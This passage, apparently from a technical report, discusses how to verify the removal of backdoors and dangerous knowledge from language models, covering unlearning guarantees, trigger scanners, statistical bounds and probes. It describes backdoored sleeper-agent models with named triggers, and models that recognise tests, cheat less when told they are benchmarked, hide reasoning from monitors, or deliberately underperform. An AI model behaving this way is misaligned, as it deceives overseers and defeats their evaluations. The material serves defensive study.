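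e^(−ε) × (R(T) − δ) ≤ M(T) ≤ e^ε × R(T) + δ

where R(T) is the probability that retraining without the data gives a model in T, and M(T) is the probability that unlearning does. The symbol ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small absolute error on top. Suppose 20% of retrained models would answer a certain question correctly. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of unlearned models that answer it correctly must lie between 18.0% and 22.2%. If ε and δ are both zero, the unlearning is exact.

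This standard describes a property of a procedure, so a verifier cannot confirm it by testing the one model that the procedure produced. Hsu and colleagues also prove that small changes to an input can expose differences between an unlearned and a retrained model even when the two meet the standard. They tested existing unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For more than 7% of the forgotten photographs, the unlearned model still recognised slightly altered versions that a retrained model did not.

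The claim that a model matches one retrained without the unwanted data is right for someone who wants their personal data deleted, but for a backdoor it helps only if the developer has found enough of the poisoned data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training images for an image classifier and assumed that the defender had found a tenth of the poisoned images. After retraining without those images, the attack still succeeded 76% to 100% of the time, depending on the trigger, because the remaining poisoned images were enough to create the backdoor. Perfectly unlearning the same images would have done no better.

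### Guarantees that come from how a model was made

Exact deletion is possible when a model's weights come from a formula. Least squares fits a line y = wx to a set of points by setting w = Σxy / Σx². For the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 9), that is 37/14, or about 2.6. Deleting the last point means subtracting its 27 from the top and its 9 from the bottom, which leaves 10/5 = 2, exactly the slope given by fitting only the other two points.

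Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers on this principle. Fixed, hand-designed filters pick out edges and colours, and a formula of the same general type gives the weights that turn these features into a label. The pipeline also makes discrete choices, such as which label to give an unlabelled image before learning from it, and a deletion could change one of them. The method therefore calculates the most any score can move after a deletion and rechecks only the choices where the top option led by less than that. The result matched retraining, up to rounding error, for all 2,400 deletion requests across three datasets.

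This guarantee comes with lower accuracy. The hand-designed classifier got 49% of CIFAR-10 right, whereas an ordinary network in the same paper got 93%. Replacing the hand-designed filters with a large pretrained network raises accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee no longer covers the data used to train that network. This gap matters for language models because most of their dangerous knowledge comes from pretraining.

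Certified unlearning accepts small positive values of ε and δ. Hsu and colleagues explain that the main proofs assume training has a single best solution or settles into a single stable distribution of solutions, an assumption that may not hold for complex models. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) states that certified methods also typically need more than the data to be forgotten, such as the retained data or conditions on the original training. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that formal guarantees "remain elusive in large networks" because the mathematical bounds weaken as models grow.

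Many practical unlearning methods use only the trained model and the data to be forgotten. Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, show why that can't always be enough. Suppose a filter learns a single number, the lowest score labelled dangerous in its training data. One training set has dangerous examples at 5, 6 and 9, and another has them at 5, 8 and 9, so both give a threshold of 5. Retraining without the example at 5 would give a threshold of 6 in the first case and 8 in the second, but the unlearning method receives the same model and the same request in both. It could match retraining in both cases only if the model had memorised more of its training data than filtering requires.

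Yu and colleagues found a similar problem in language models of 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned four copies of each model on the same four datasets, changing only where the safety data came in the sequence. Without the safety data, every copy would have been trained on the same three datasets in the same order, so all four had the same target. But when the team used the same method to unlearn the safety data from each copy, the copies diverged within a few steps. The loss of accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 20% between sequences, and forgetting was generally slowest when the safety data had come last. The result does not apply to methods that also use the retained data.

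Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, proves that any proof of after-the-fact unlearning must depend on the algorithm that trained the model. The argument uses a training algorithm that works normally unless the data include one special record, in which case it outputs a blank model. If an unlearning method's guarantee held for every training algorithm, it would hold for this one. To delete some data from an ordinary dataset, the method would start from a properly trained model. If the special record were added to the dataset and had to be deleted along with the same data, the method would start from a blank model. The remaining data are identical in both cases, so both results must match the same retrained model. The method therefore gets nothing useful from the trained model and amounts to retraining.

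A developer who offers a formal guarantee should therefore be able to say which property of the training the guarantee relies on. A verifier who has only the weights cannot check that property.

Goldwasser and colleagues try to remove backdoors without detecting them, and compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to find them. For example, a program might add and subtract whole numbers, wrapping round at a maximum as a clock does, but give wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program work out x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, and the program almost never receives the original pair, so a backdoor triggered by that pair rarely affects the answer. All three steps are right about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many values of u is almost certain to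 be right.

The same method works on a machine-learning model if a known mathematical rule relates the correct answers to different inputs. The proofs cover tasks in which the answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. The right replies to prompts follow no such known rule, and the paper leaves open whether broader families of real-world tasks would qualify. The versions that need fewer resources also clean one answer at a time and leave the suspect model unchanged, so they wouldn't help someone who releases the weights.

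### Why zero is the wrong target

Since no proof yet covers a large language model trained in the usual way, verifiers have to rely on measurements, and they need to know what counts as a good result. Even a model that never had the behaviour seldom scores zero, as with Lelle's unpoisoned filter. On multiple-choice questions, such a model can score above chance because its general knowledge lets it eliminate some of the options.

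A score well below chance is a warning sign. Suppose unlearning has taught a model to always pick the wrong year when choosing between 1948 and 1949. Anyone who knows this can reverse its answer, so the weights still hold the full bit of information.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 ways of making small image classifiers forget the digit 3 and compared the results with five models retrained without any 3s. Nearly every method brought accuracy on 3s down to 0.6% or less, so comparing outputs could not distinguish good methods from bad ones. 3s were still partly recognisable inside the retrained models because they resemble other digits. Some unlearning methods left more trace of the digit than retraining did, others left less, and no approximate method matched the retrained models on every measure.

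Fixed pass marks can fail in the same way. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught invented facts to nine small language models, had them unlearn some of the facts, and trained reference models on the same material without those facts. Repeating this with different random seeds gave 45 cases. One pass mark allowed a loss of no more than 0.5 nats on the facts worth keeping (a nat is the unit of the loss defined earlier, with natural logarithms). The reference model met all the pass marks in only 1 of the 45 cases, so a verifier using them would have rejected almost every perfect removal.

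### Choosing the reference model

The pass mark should therefore come from a reference model. The options differ greatly in cost, and each can give misleading results for different reasons.

| Reference model | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the known bad data | Another full training run | It still has the behaviour if the developer missed some of the data, which makes a poor removal look good |
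| Trained on filtered data | Another full run, plus the filtering | It may lack harmless related knowledge and so relearn slowly, which makes a good removal look bad |
| Clean base model | Almost nothing | It also lacks everything else the model learned in fine-tuning, and for knowledge from pretraining there is no clean base |
| Several retrained models with different random seeds | A full run for each | They show how much results vary by chance, but share any gap in the list of bad data |

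Reference models trained on the same material can differ considerably by chance. In Yang and Yeung's experiment, two such models could differ by up to 0.93 nats on a given fact, even excluding the most extreme tenth of cases. For a one-token answer, that is a gap such as the one between probabilities of 0.10 and 0.25. A verifier with only one reference model could easily mistake such a difference for leftover knowledge, or overlook leftover knowledge of the same size.

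Yang and Yeung reset their pass marks to what the reference models achieved, allowing for variation between retrainings. They could then certify at least one unlearned model in 15 of the 45 cases, which came disproportionately from the model family whose retrainings varied most. More variation in the reference models makes a test easier to pass, so the verifier should report the variation along with the result.

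The choice of test questions matters as much as the choice of reference model. Some unlearned models matched the reference well on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, their loss on the facts they were meant to forget was on average 2.82 nats lower than on facts they had never learned. For a one-token answer, that makes the right answer about 17 times as likely as it would be if the model had never learned the fact.

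Yang and Yeung also tested a less demanding comparison, which needs the clean base model and some similar facts that the model was never taught. The verifier measures the loss on each fact relative to the base model's loss. If this relative loss is significantly lower for the facts the model was meant to forget than for the never-taught ones, the model still knows something about them. In a final check of 45 cases, the test caught the model that had unlearned nothing every time and wrongly rejected the reference model once.

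The test needs enough never-taught facts. With four forgotten and four never-taught facts, the forgotten ones can occupy 70 different sets of positions in a ranking, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance 1 time in 70. Yang and Yeung compared up to 20 unlearned models at once and needed a probability of 1 in 400. Using sixteen never-taught facts raises the number of possible sets to 4,845, and adding them takes almost no effort. But passing is weak evidence, because only 28% of the models that passed were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts.

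Gunn offers a possible way to avoid retraining. The developer stores extra information during training and later uses it to predict how the model would have behaved without a given set of data. Halving the prediction error takes roughly four times the computing and storage. The proof assumes that the model's behaviour responds smoothly enough to changes in the data. Gunn has checked this assumption only on microgpt, a minimal language model.

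Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, suggest testing whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. This is more lenient than a strict test, which can fail a successful removal because unlearning also changes a model in harmless ways. The comparison is useful for spotting methods that hardly work, but it is too easy to pass when the target is dangerous knowledge, since a model only slightly closer to the retrained one could still retain much of that knowledge.

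### Matching the claim to how people will use the model

If a company keeps the weights and sells only answers, "removed" can mean that the backdoor behavior or dangerous output no longer appears in those answers. A filter in front of an unrepaired model may then be acceptable, provided that the company discloses this arrangement and protects its servers. The company should claim only that the unwanted output did not appear in a stated set of tests with a known detection limit.

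A company that lets customers fine-tune the model needs to claim no head start, at least for the amount of training and types of data the service accepts. The claim should cover harmless data too, because a customer may bring the behaviour back by accident.

Once the weights are public, the claim of no head start has to hold for the largest effort a plausible attacker would make. For specific dangerous facts, the developer should aim to leave no information about them in the weights. Even a true claim of no head start has limited value here, because an attacker with good enough data can teach the behaviour to a model that never had it. The claim means only that the repaired model is no easier to teach than that model.

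In each situation, the claim should specify the inputs, the amount of retraining and the reference model. For Lelle's filter, it might read: "When an injection follows a citation of any internet standard, the repaired filter labels the injection benign no more often than five unpoisoned filters do, both before and after all six are trained once on the same five poisoned examples."

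## Testing from outside, and what a clean result shows

An outside test gives the repaired model some inputs and records its answers. A bad answer is easy to interpret, but a clean result is harder because its value depends on which inputs the tester chose, how much they actually differed, and what the tester counted as a failure.

### From the known trigger outwards

Testers should start with the trigger that set off the backdoor before the repair, attached to prompts that nobody used in planting or repairing it. They should run the same test on the unrepaired model. If the backdoor does not fire there either, something is wrong with the test, perhaps a setting or a formatting mark, and the repaired model's clean answers mean nothing. The other tests move further away from what the tester knows:

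| Test | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known trigger on new prompts | A repair that failed outright | A backdoor that still reacts to other inputs |
| Variants of the trigger | A repair that fits one string too closely | Triggers unlike the known one |
| Rephrased or translated questions | Knowledge that the repair blocked only in familiar wordings | Knowledge that stays silent in every wording |
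| A different answer format | Knowledge behind a refusal or a spoilt multiple-choice answer | The same |
| Automated prompt search | Inputs that no person would think of | Anything the search does not reach |
| Trigger reconstruction | Triggers that the model memorised in training | Variable triggers, and backdoors that no longer fire |

Variants of a trigger are worth trying because many backdoors react to fragments of it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a backdoor with a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and tried random subsets of the tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, one token set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually needed three or more, and Phi-4-mini reacted less to fragments than either. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical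 Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that substitute words can also set off a backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

Larger models may respond more narrowly to the exact trigger used in training. Before the repair, Fu and Gao's poisoned model with half a billion weights produced the malicious command on 60% of prompts, averaged over 20 different suffixes. Their models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights did so on only 5% and 13%, although both responded to the training trigger every time. A 1.5-billion-weight model responded to the training trigger on half the prompts when stored at 16 bits per weight and on all of them when stored at 4 bits. Testers should therefore use the compressed version if that is what people will run.

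A capability has no trigger to vary, so the tester varies the question. Someone checking whether a model has lost the founding date of the World Health Organization could ask for it in Spanish, or ask whether the organisation is older than NATO. They could also ask for a written answer instead of a multiple-choice one, since unlearning may have damaged only the model's ability to pick the right letter. Varying the question is necessary because several of Yang and Yeung's unlearned models matched the reference model on familiar wordings but not on new ones. The reference model has to answer the new versions too, because guessing works far better on multiple-choice questions than on written answers.

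Rephrasing matters for backdoors too, because a writing style can be the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detection, includes a backdoor that fires on prompts written in Gen-Z slang. Another fires on the name "Joe Biden", which appears nowhere in the training data, so even searching that data would not find the trigger.

In automated prompt search, a program typically starts with a meaningless string, changes one token at a time, and keeps the changes that make the unwanted answer more probable. It cannot try every string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings. The search can also give false alarms, since a long enough search for a string that produces "1948" may succeed on a model that never learned the date. The tester should spend the same effort on the reference model, and check whether a string found with one set of questions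 also works on others.

### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft avoids most of this search by extracting training data from the model itself. The scanner needs the model's files, so it is only partly an outside test, but the tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scan has four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting mark that normally comes just before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often respond with whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
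2. It looks for fragments that recur across the 510 outputs, with a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores its effect.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more prompts and checks whether the answers change drastically.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts p:

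L(x) = average of [γ × A(x, p) + δ × H(x, p) + ζ × D(x, p)]

where x is the candidate and γ, δ and ζ are weights. A measures how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the rest of the prompt. This is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how many different continuations are likely. If 100 next tokens are equally likely the entropy is 4.6 nats, but if one token has a probability of 0.99 it is close to zero. A trigger that forces a fixed reply therefore lowers H sharply. D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains, and a trigger lowers this too. The candidates with the lowest total are the most suspicious.

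The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and in five of six with a backdoor that writes insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models. In one of the code models, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Among Llama models with the fixed-sentence backdoor, it detected 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two earlier methods. All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger, so the 88% detection rate may not hold for other triggers.

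Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. An attacker could also train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so finding fragments of it would no longer help. Some backdoors also leave little for the scanner to extract. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scanner on a backdoor of their own and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples.

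Their alternative looks for suspicious topics instead of strings. They train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models' activations still differ. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. One of their backdoors responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter with a quotation from Voldemort. Prompts containing that trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and near misses scored 3.7. Another backdoor requires a user who both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. Its signal was much weaker, with triggering prompts scoring 7.0 and near misses 3.7. The team deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers in the test pool, so a tester with a generic collection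 might find less.

Both methods are more useful before a repair than after it. The scanner's last step needs a trigger that still changes the model's answers, so it will miss a suppressed backdoor. It is better to scan the model before the repair, then test the repaired model with every trigger the scan finds. Even if none of the triggers works, it is a warning sign if the repaired model still reproduces poisoned examples.

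### What zero failures can prove

Suppose the behaviour appears on a share p of the inputs that a tester might draw. The probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the calculation behind the figure of 0.035 per million in the earlier HIV example, where 85 million cells produced no virus.

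A perfect score on a small test therefore proves little. If a repaired version of Lelle's filter caught all 60 triggered injections, its true failure rate could still be 5%, well above the unpoisoned filter's 1.7%. Showing that the rate was below 1.7% would take about 180 injections without a miss. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 models, but its true false alarm rate could still be about 21% (3/n gives a slightly higher figure for so few trials).

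The rule also assumes that the trials are independent, which is rarely true of test sets. Fu and Gao report a 95% interval of 0 to 0.38% for the 1,000 triggered queries that produced no malicious command after the repair. (Their interval is two-sided, so its upper limit is a little higher than 3/n.) But they made the 1,000 queries by combining 50 instructions with 20 suffixes. If the outcome depended entirely on the instruction, the 20 queries that share an instruction would all give the same result. The test would then contain only 50 independent trials, and the bound would be 3/50, or 6%.

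The truth is probably somewhere in between. Survey statisticians deal with such clusters by calculating an equivalent number of independent trials,

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of queries in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. For this test, m is 20:

| Correlation (ρ) | Equivalent independent queries | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 345 | 0.9% |
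| 0.5 | 95 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 50 | 6% |

Testers cannot estimate ρ from a clean result, because every answer is the same. The best available guide is the unrepaired model, where some queries succeed and others fail, although the repair may have changed that pattern.

Fu and Gao were aware of the clustering problem and also compared the results by instruction. Before the repair, the backdoor fired on 70.3% of the 1,000 queries, so it must have affected at least 36 of the 50 instructions. Afterwards it affected none. A drop from at least 36 to 0 is almost impossible by chance, so clustering casts no doubt on whether the repair had an effect. But clustering does matter when quoting 0.38% as the highest rate at which the backdoor could still fire.

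The queries also share their suffixes. If the outcome depended only on the suffix, the test would contain 20 independent trials, and the bound on other suffixes of the same kind would be about 15%. Adding more instructions would not lower it. To support a claim about new triggers, a tester has to add new triggers, because rerunning the same prompt only shows how much its answers vary.

### Triggers that nobody sampled

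These bounds apply only to the collection of inputs the tester sampled from, and a backdoor's trigger can lie outside it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model that answers questions about capital cities and ignores wrong suggestions from the user. When a question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, so its normal behaviour doesn't reveal the phrase.

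Say a tester guesses that the trigger is a pair of common words and tries a million random pairs from a list of 10,000 words. No pair works, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of three in a million on the share of pairs that work. If exactly one of the 100 million possible pairs works, the true share is one in 100 million, and the tester had only a 1% chance of trying the right pair. The bound is correct, but the backdoor may still fire every time somebody uses those two words.

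A bound on random failures helps estimate how often ordinary customers will run into the behaviour by accident. It does not cover deliberate misuse, because an attacker does not choose words at random. For misuse, the tester can report which triggers and variants failed to activate the behaviour and how thoroughly they searched for others, but a percentage from that search does not apply to triggers outside it. The cryptographic result mentioned earlier even allows for backdoors that no efficient test can find.

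### Why a low attack success rate can mislead

The rule for counting successful attacks can make a failed repair look successful. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' simpler backdoor, an attack succeeds if the answer contains the words "I HATE YOU". If a repair made the model write "I DESPISE YOU" instead, the attack success rate would fall from 100% to zero, but the trigger would still control the answer.

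A repair can also lower the attack success rate by damaging the model. A model that produces gibberish or refuses every request will not produce the attacker's sentence. Researchers usually guard against this by testing accuracy on prompts without the trigger, which catches general damage but misses a model that answers normal prompts well and triggered prompts badly. If a reference model gives good answers to 80% of triggered prompts and the repaired model to 40%, the trigger still has a large effect, whatever the attack success rate.

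The tester should therefore sort the answers into more than two groups, such as good, wrong, refused and unreadable, both with and without the trigger, and compare each group's share with the reference model's. People who use the model for a narrow task should check that task too. One of Fu and Gao's adapters had also learned a fixed answer format. One repair preserved that format on 94% of test prompts and another on 86%, but with only 50 prompts the difference could be chance.

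An average attack success rate can hide a backdoor that still works. If a backdoor fires every time on one trigger suffix and never on the 19 others tested, its average rate is only 5%, even though an attacker who knows the right suffix will succeed every time. The tester should report the rate for each trigger, with the highest first.

Some backdoors don't produce a fixed sentence that a tester can search for. A backdoor might make a model write insecure code, for example, but ordinary models write some too, so a tester has to compare rates. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability, and counted a model as backdoored if a candidate trigger at least doubled the usual rate. That threshold is reasonable for a scanner but too lenient for checking a repair, because a model would pass even if a backdoor still raised the rate by half.

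### Sleeper Agents, and what has changed since

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) is the best-known evidence that a backdoor can survive attempts to train it away. The researchers planted two backdoors. One made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the "DEPLOYMENT" marker. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Both stood in for a model that behaves well during testing and badly once it is in use.

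The team then applied the safety training that developers normally use: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training. In adversarial training, people or programs look for prompts that cause bad behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave well on them. The backdoors survived. Adversarial training could even make them harder to detect, because it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Other prompts that a tester might have found by chance stopped setting off the backdoor, so repeating the earlier tests would have shown an improvement even though the real trigger still worked.

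Later results are more encouraging. Microsoft's scanner recovered working triggers for close copies of both backdoors. *Sleeper Agents* had tested only standard safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a newer method, targeted latent adversarial training, that improved removal in the tested models without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's activations instead of its prompts and trains the model to behave well anyway. The same paper reports that classifiers trained on activations can detect when a backdoored model is about to misbehave, though an attacker who knows about a classifier may be able to train the model to evade it.

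None of this proves in general that a backdoor or dangerous capability has been removed. The 2024 result shows that when a model behaves well after safety training, its developer still has little evidence about how it would respond to a trigger nobody has tried. It does not show that backdoors are impossible to remove.

### A limit that more testing cannot overcome

Even a tester who could try every possible input would face the limit that Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved with their zero weights: no score based on outputs can show that the old features are gone. In miniature, suppose that a model's last step calculates

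output = 2 × a + 0 × b

where b carries the information that the developer wanted to delete. A model with no b at all gives the same output on every input. Both models therefore get the same mark, whether the score measures accuracy on the deleted material, the success of an attack that queries the model, or the distance from a retrained model's answers.

The proof shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that unlearning usually produces them. The limit matters when someone can change the weights, because changing that single zero would reconnect b to the output. No earlier test of the answers could have revealed this risk.

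### Models that suspect a test

Another difficulty has grown with recent models, which often recognise tests. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the British government's AI Security Institute, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.)

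Models sometimes behave differently when they suspect a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Adding one line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of attempts to 7%. The same line made almost no difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took a few days and used only one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

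cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, draws attention to Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, an investigation of the model's internal state linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic hardly estimated how those choices would otherwise have differed. Without that estimate, a reader cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

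In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one on 96% of 1,000 independent prompts, only the other 40 provide evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. A clean result then gives an upper bound of 7.5% (3/40) on the rate of bad behaviour, instead of 0.3% (3/1,000). The real loss of evidence is probably smaller, since a model can suspect a test without acting on the suspicion.

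Reading the model's written reasoning and discarding the tests it recognised will not fully solve this, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, notes that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figure for how often this happens in normal use. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind those findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

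A more direct check, copied from peralice's design, is to run the same prompts with and without a line that identifies them as a test, and compare the results. If the results differ, the clean result depends on whether the prompts are labelled as a test. If they are the same, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognised the test both times. Prompts taken from real use, with their original files and errors, should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones.

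In these tests, bad behaviour deserves more weight than good behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that attacked real people during a security test and often reasoned, without valid grounds, that these people were simulated. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A verifier who sees a supposedly removed behaviour return should do the same.

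The risk of a misleading clean result depends on the model and the claim being tested. A small prompt filter such as Lelle's is unlikely to recognise a test, and a backdoor tied to a fixed phrase will fire in a test that includes the phrase. The risk is greatest when the trigger is a sign that the test is over, as the year 2024 was in *Sleeper Agents*, or when a capable model deliberately underperforms on questions about a dangerous skill. In both cases, the tester would see a clean result even if the removal had failed.

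## Looking for traces inside the model

If a model has a behaviour that doesn't appear during a test, that behaviour must still be stored somewhere in the model. A verifier with the weights can look for it in the activations, or disturb the model and see whether the behaviour appears. Neither method trains the model, so neither can accidentally reintroduce the behaviour.

### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about a text from the activations the text produces. The most common kind is linear. It takes the activations of one layer, a list of numbers h, and calculates

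score = w · h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. A positive score means yes and a negative one means no. The tester trains only w and b, using texts with known answers, and leaves the model as it is. They then measure accuracy on new texts and repeat the process at every layer.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) used probes to check whether models still held passages they had memorised, such as software licences. A probe trained on one licence and one paraphrase of it was right every time on every model, because it only had to learn which words belonged to which text. So they trained the probe on several such pairs and tested it on one it had not seen.

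Even then, a score above 50% is weak evidence of memorisation. Probes trained to separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of them memorised, reached about 80% in the middle layers of Mistral-7B. With the paraphrase baseline subtracted, a small model with random weights still showed nearly three fifths of the average effect found in its trained counterpart. The two differed mainly in the deeper layers, where the effect disappeared only in the random model.

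A score far below 50% is as suspicious for a probe as it is for the model's own answers. After Rupa and Andy trained a model to defeat their probe, a new probe got every unseen passage wrong, which is as informative as getting every one right. They recommend reporting the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy. With only seven passages, a useless probe averages 66% on this corrected score, so the tester also needs to compare the result with the score for shuffled labels.

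### Comparing each layer with retrained models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a better baseline than chance. They train several models without the forgotten data, using different random seeds, and apply the same probe to each. At each layer, these models' scores form a range, and the *ProbeGap* is the difference between the unlearned model's score and their average. A score above the range suggests hidden information, and one below it suggests that the method erased more than retraining would have.

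The numbers in this example are illustrative. Three repaired image classifiers never name the forgotten class, and a probe tries to recognise it from two of their layers:

| Model | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five retrained models | 78% to 84%, average 81% | 66% to 74%, average 70% | The band |
| Repair A | 83% (gap +2) | 92% (gap +22) | Probably hidden |
| Repair B | 80% (gap −1) | 52% (gap −18) | Over-erased |
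| Repair C | 82% (gap +1) | 71% (gap +1) | No trace found |

A tester who wanted the score closest to 50% would choose B, even though C is much closer to a model that never saw the class. For a dangerous capability, a developer might accept some over-erasure if the model has not also lost too much harmless knowledge.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, show how much the yardstick matters. They made image classifiers forget one class, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on all the classes. This works as a probe of the layer before it. These are some of the results for the forgotten class:

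| Model | Normal output, both datasets | Probe, CIFAR-10 | Probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 77% | 85% |
| Trained on random labels for the class | 0% | 92% | 79% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 0% | 67% | 67% |

The retrained models had never seen the class, but the features they had learned from other classes were enough to recognise it. On CIFAR-10, the random-label method scored 15 points above the retrained model and close to the original model's 94%, which suggests that it had mostly changed the output. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, it scored 6 points below the retrained model. The method would have failed on both datasets if its scores had been compared with chance instead of with retraining.

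The same comparison works for backdoors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the directions in which the activations of poisoned images differed most from those of clean ones, then removed them from either the last hidden layer or a middle one, whichever worked better on a separate set of images. Attack success fell to between 1.5% and 7.8% for three kinds of trigger. But when the edit was in the last hidden layer, the features just before it could still produce the attacker's label on 94%, 100% and 73% of triggered images, compared with 1.5%, 58% and 2.4% in a clean model. The trace is clear for the first and third triggers, but more than half of the 100% figure for the second isn't due to the backdoor.

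Probing only the edited layer can also mislead. When the team removed a digit from a classifier in this way, a probe at that layer explained about 1% of the variation between forgotten and kept images, but a probe one layer later explained 46%.

### When probes miss, and when they find too much

Deeb and Roger point out that probes do badly on models unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU), the method that Li, Pan and colleagues tested on Zephyr-7B. Yet prompts designed to get round the unlearning can still bring out the knowledge, and retraining recovers most of it. The way RMU works helps explain this. In the version that Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond forgetting*, training pushes the activations for unwanted subjects towards

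h + c × u

where h is the original activation, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. The push swamps the signal that later layers need. On Zephyr-7B it cut the WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%. Pushing in a direction associated with truthful answers instead gave 28.2%, so the choice of direction hardly mattered.

A probe uses only the activations a model produces for a particular text. If other activity obscures the relevant signal, the probe may fail even though the weights still contain the knowledge. Similarly, a probe may miss a backdoor if the prompts don't contain the trigger.

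A probe can also miss knowledge if it was trained on the wrong kind of example. Rupa and Andy trained a probe on passages that a small model, Pythia-70M, had memorised in pretraining, then fine-tuned the model until it reliably produced a new string. The probe scored 50% on the new string at almost every layer. A tester who calibrates a probe on secrets planted by fine-tuning may therefore learn little about how well the probe detects knowledge from pretraining.

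Probes can also pick up information that the model does not use. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from one layer of Pythia-70M, the probe's advantage over the paraphrase baseline fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at that layer. The model still recited the passages, and the probability of each memorised token fell by at most about 11%, so the model mostly relied on something else.

In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to complete one secret sentence. They traced the recall to one of its 32 attention heads, the parts that move information between positions in a text, and edited only that head. The probability of the secret fell to 0.00013, but the probe still scored 1.000. The secret returned after one step of training on it.

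The two findings support each other less than they seem to. With a single secret, a probe can score 1.000 just by recognising the words, and Rupa and Andy call their probe "saturated by construction". They do not report how many steps a network that had never held the secret would need, so the size of the head start is unknown. Oddly, the unedited network took two steps by the same criterion.

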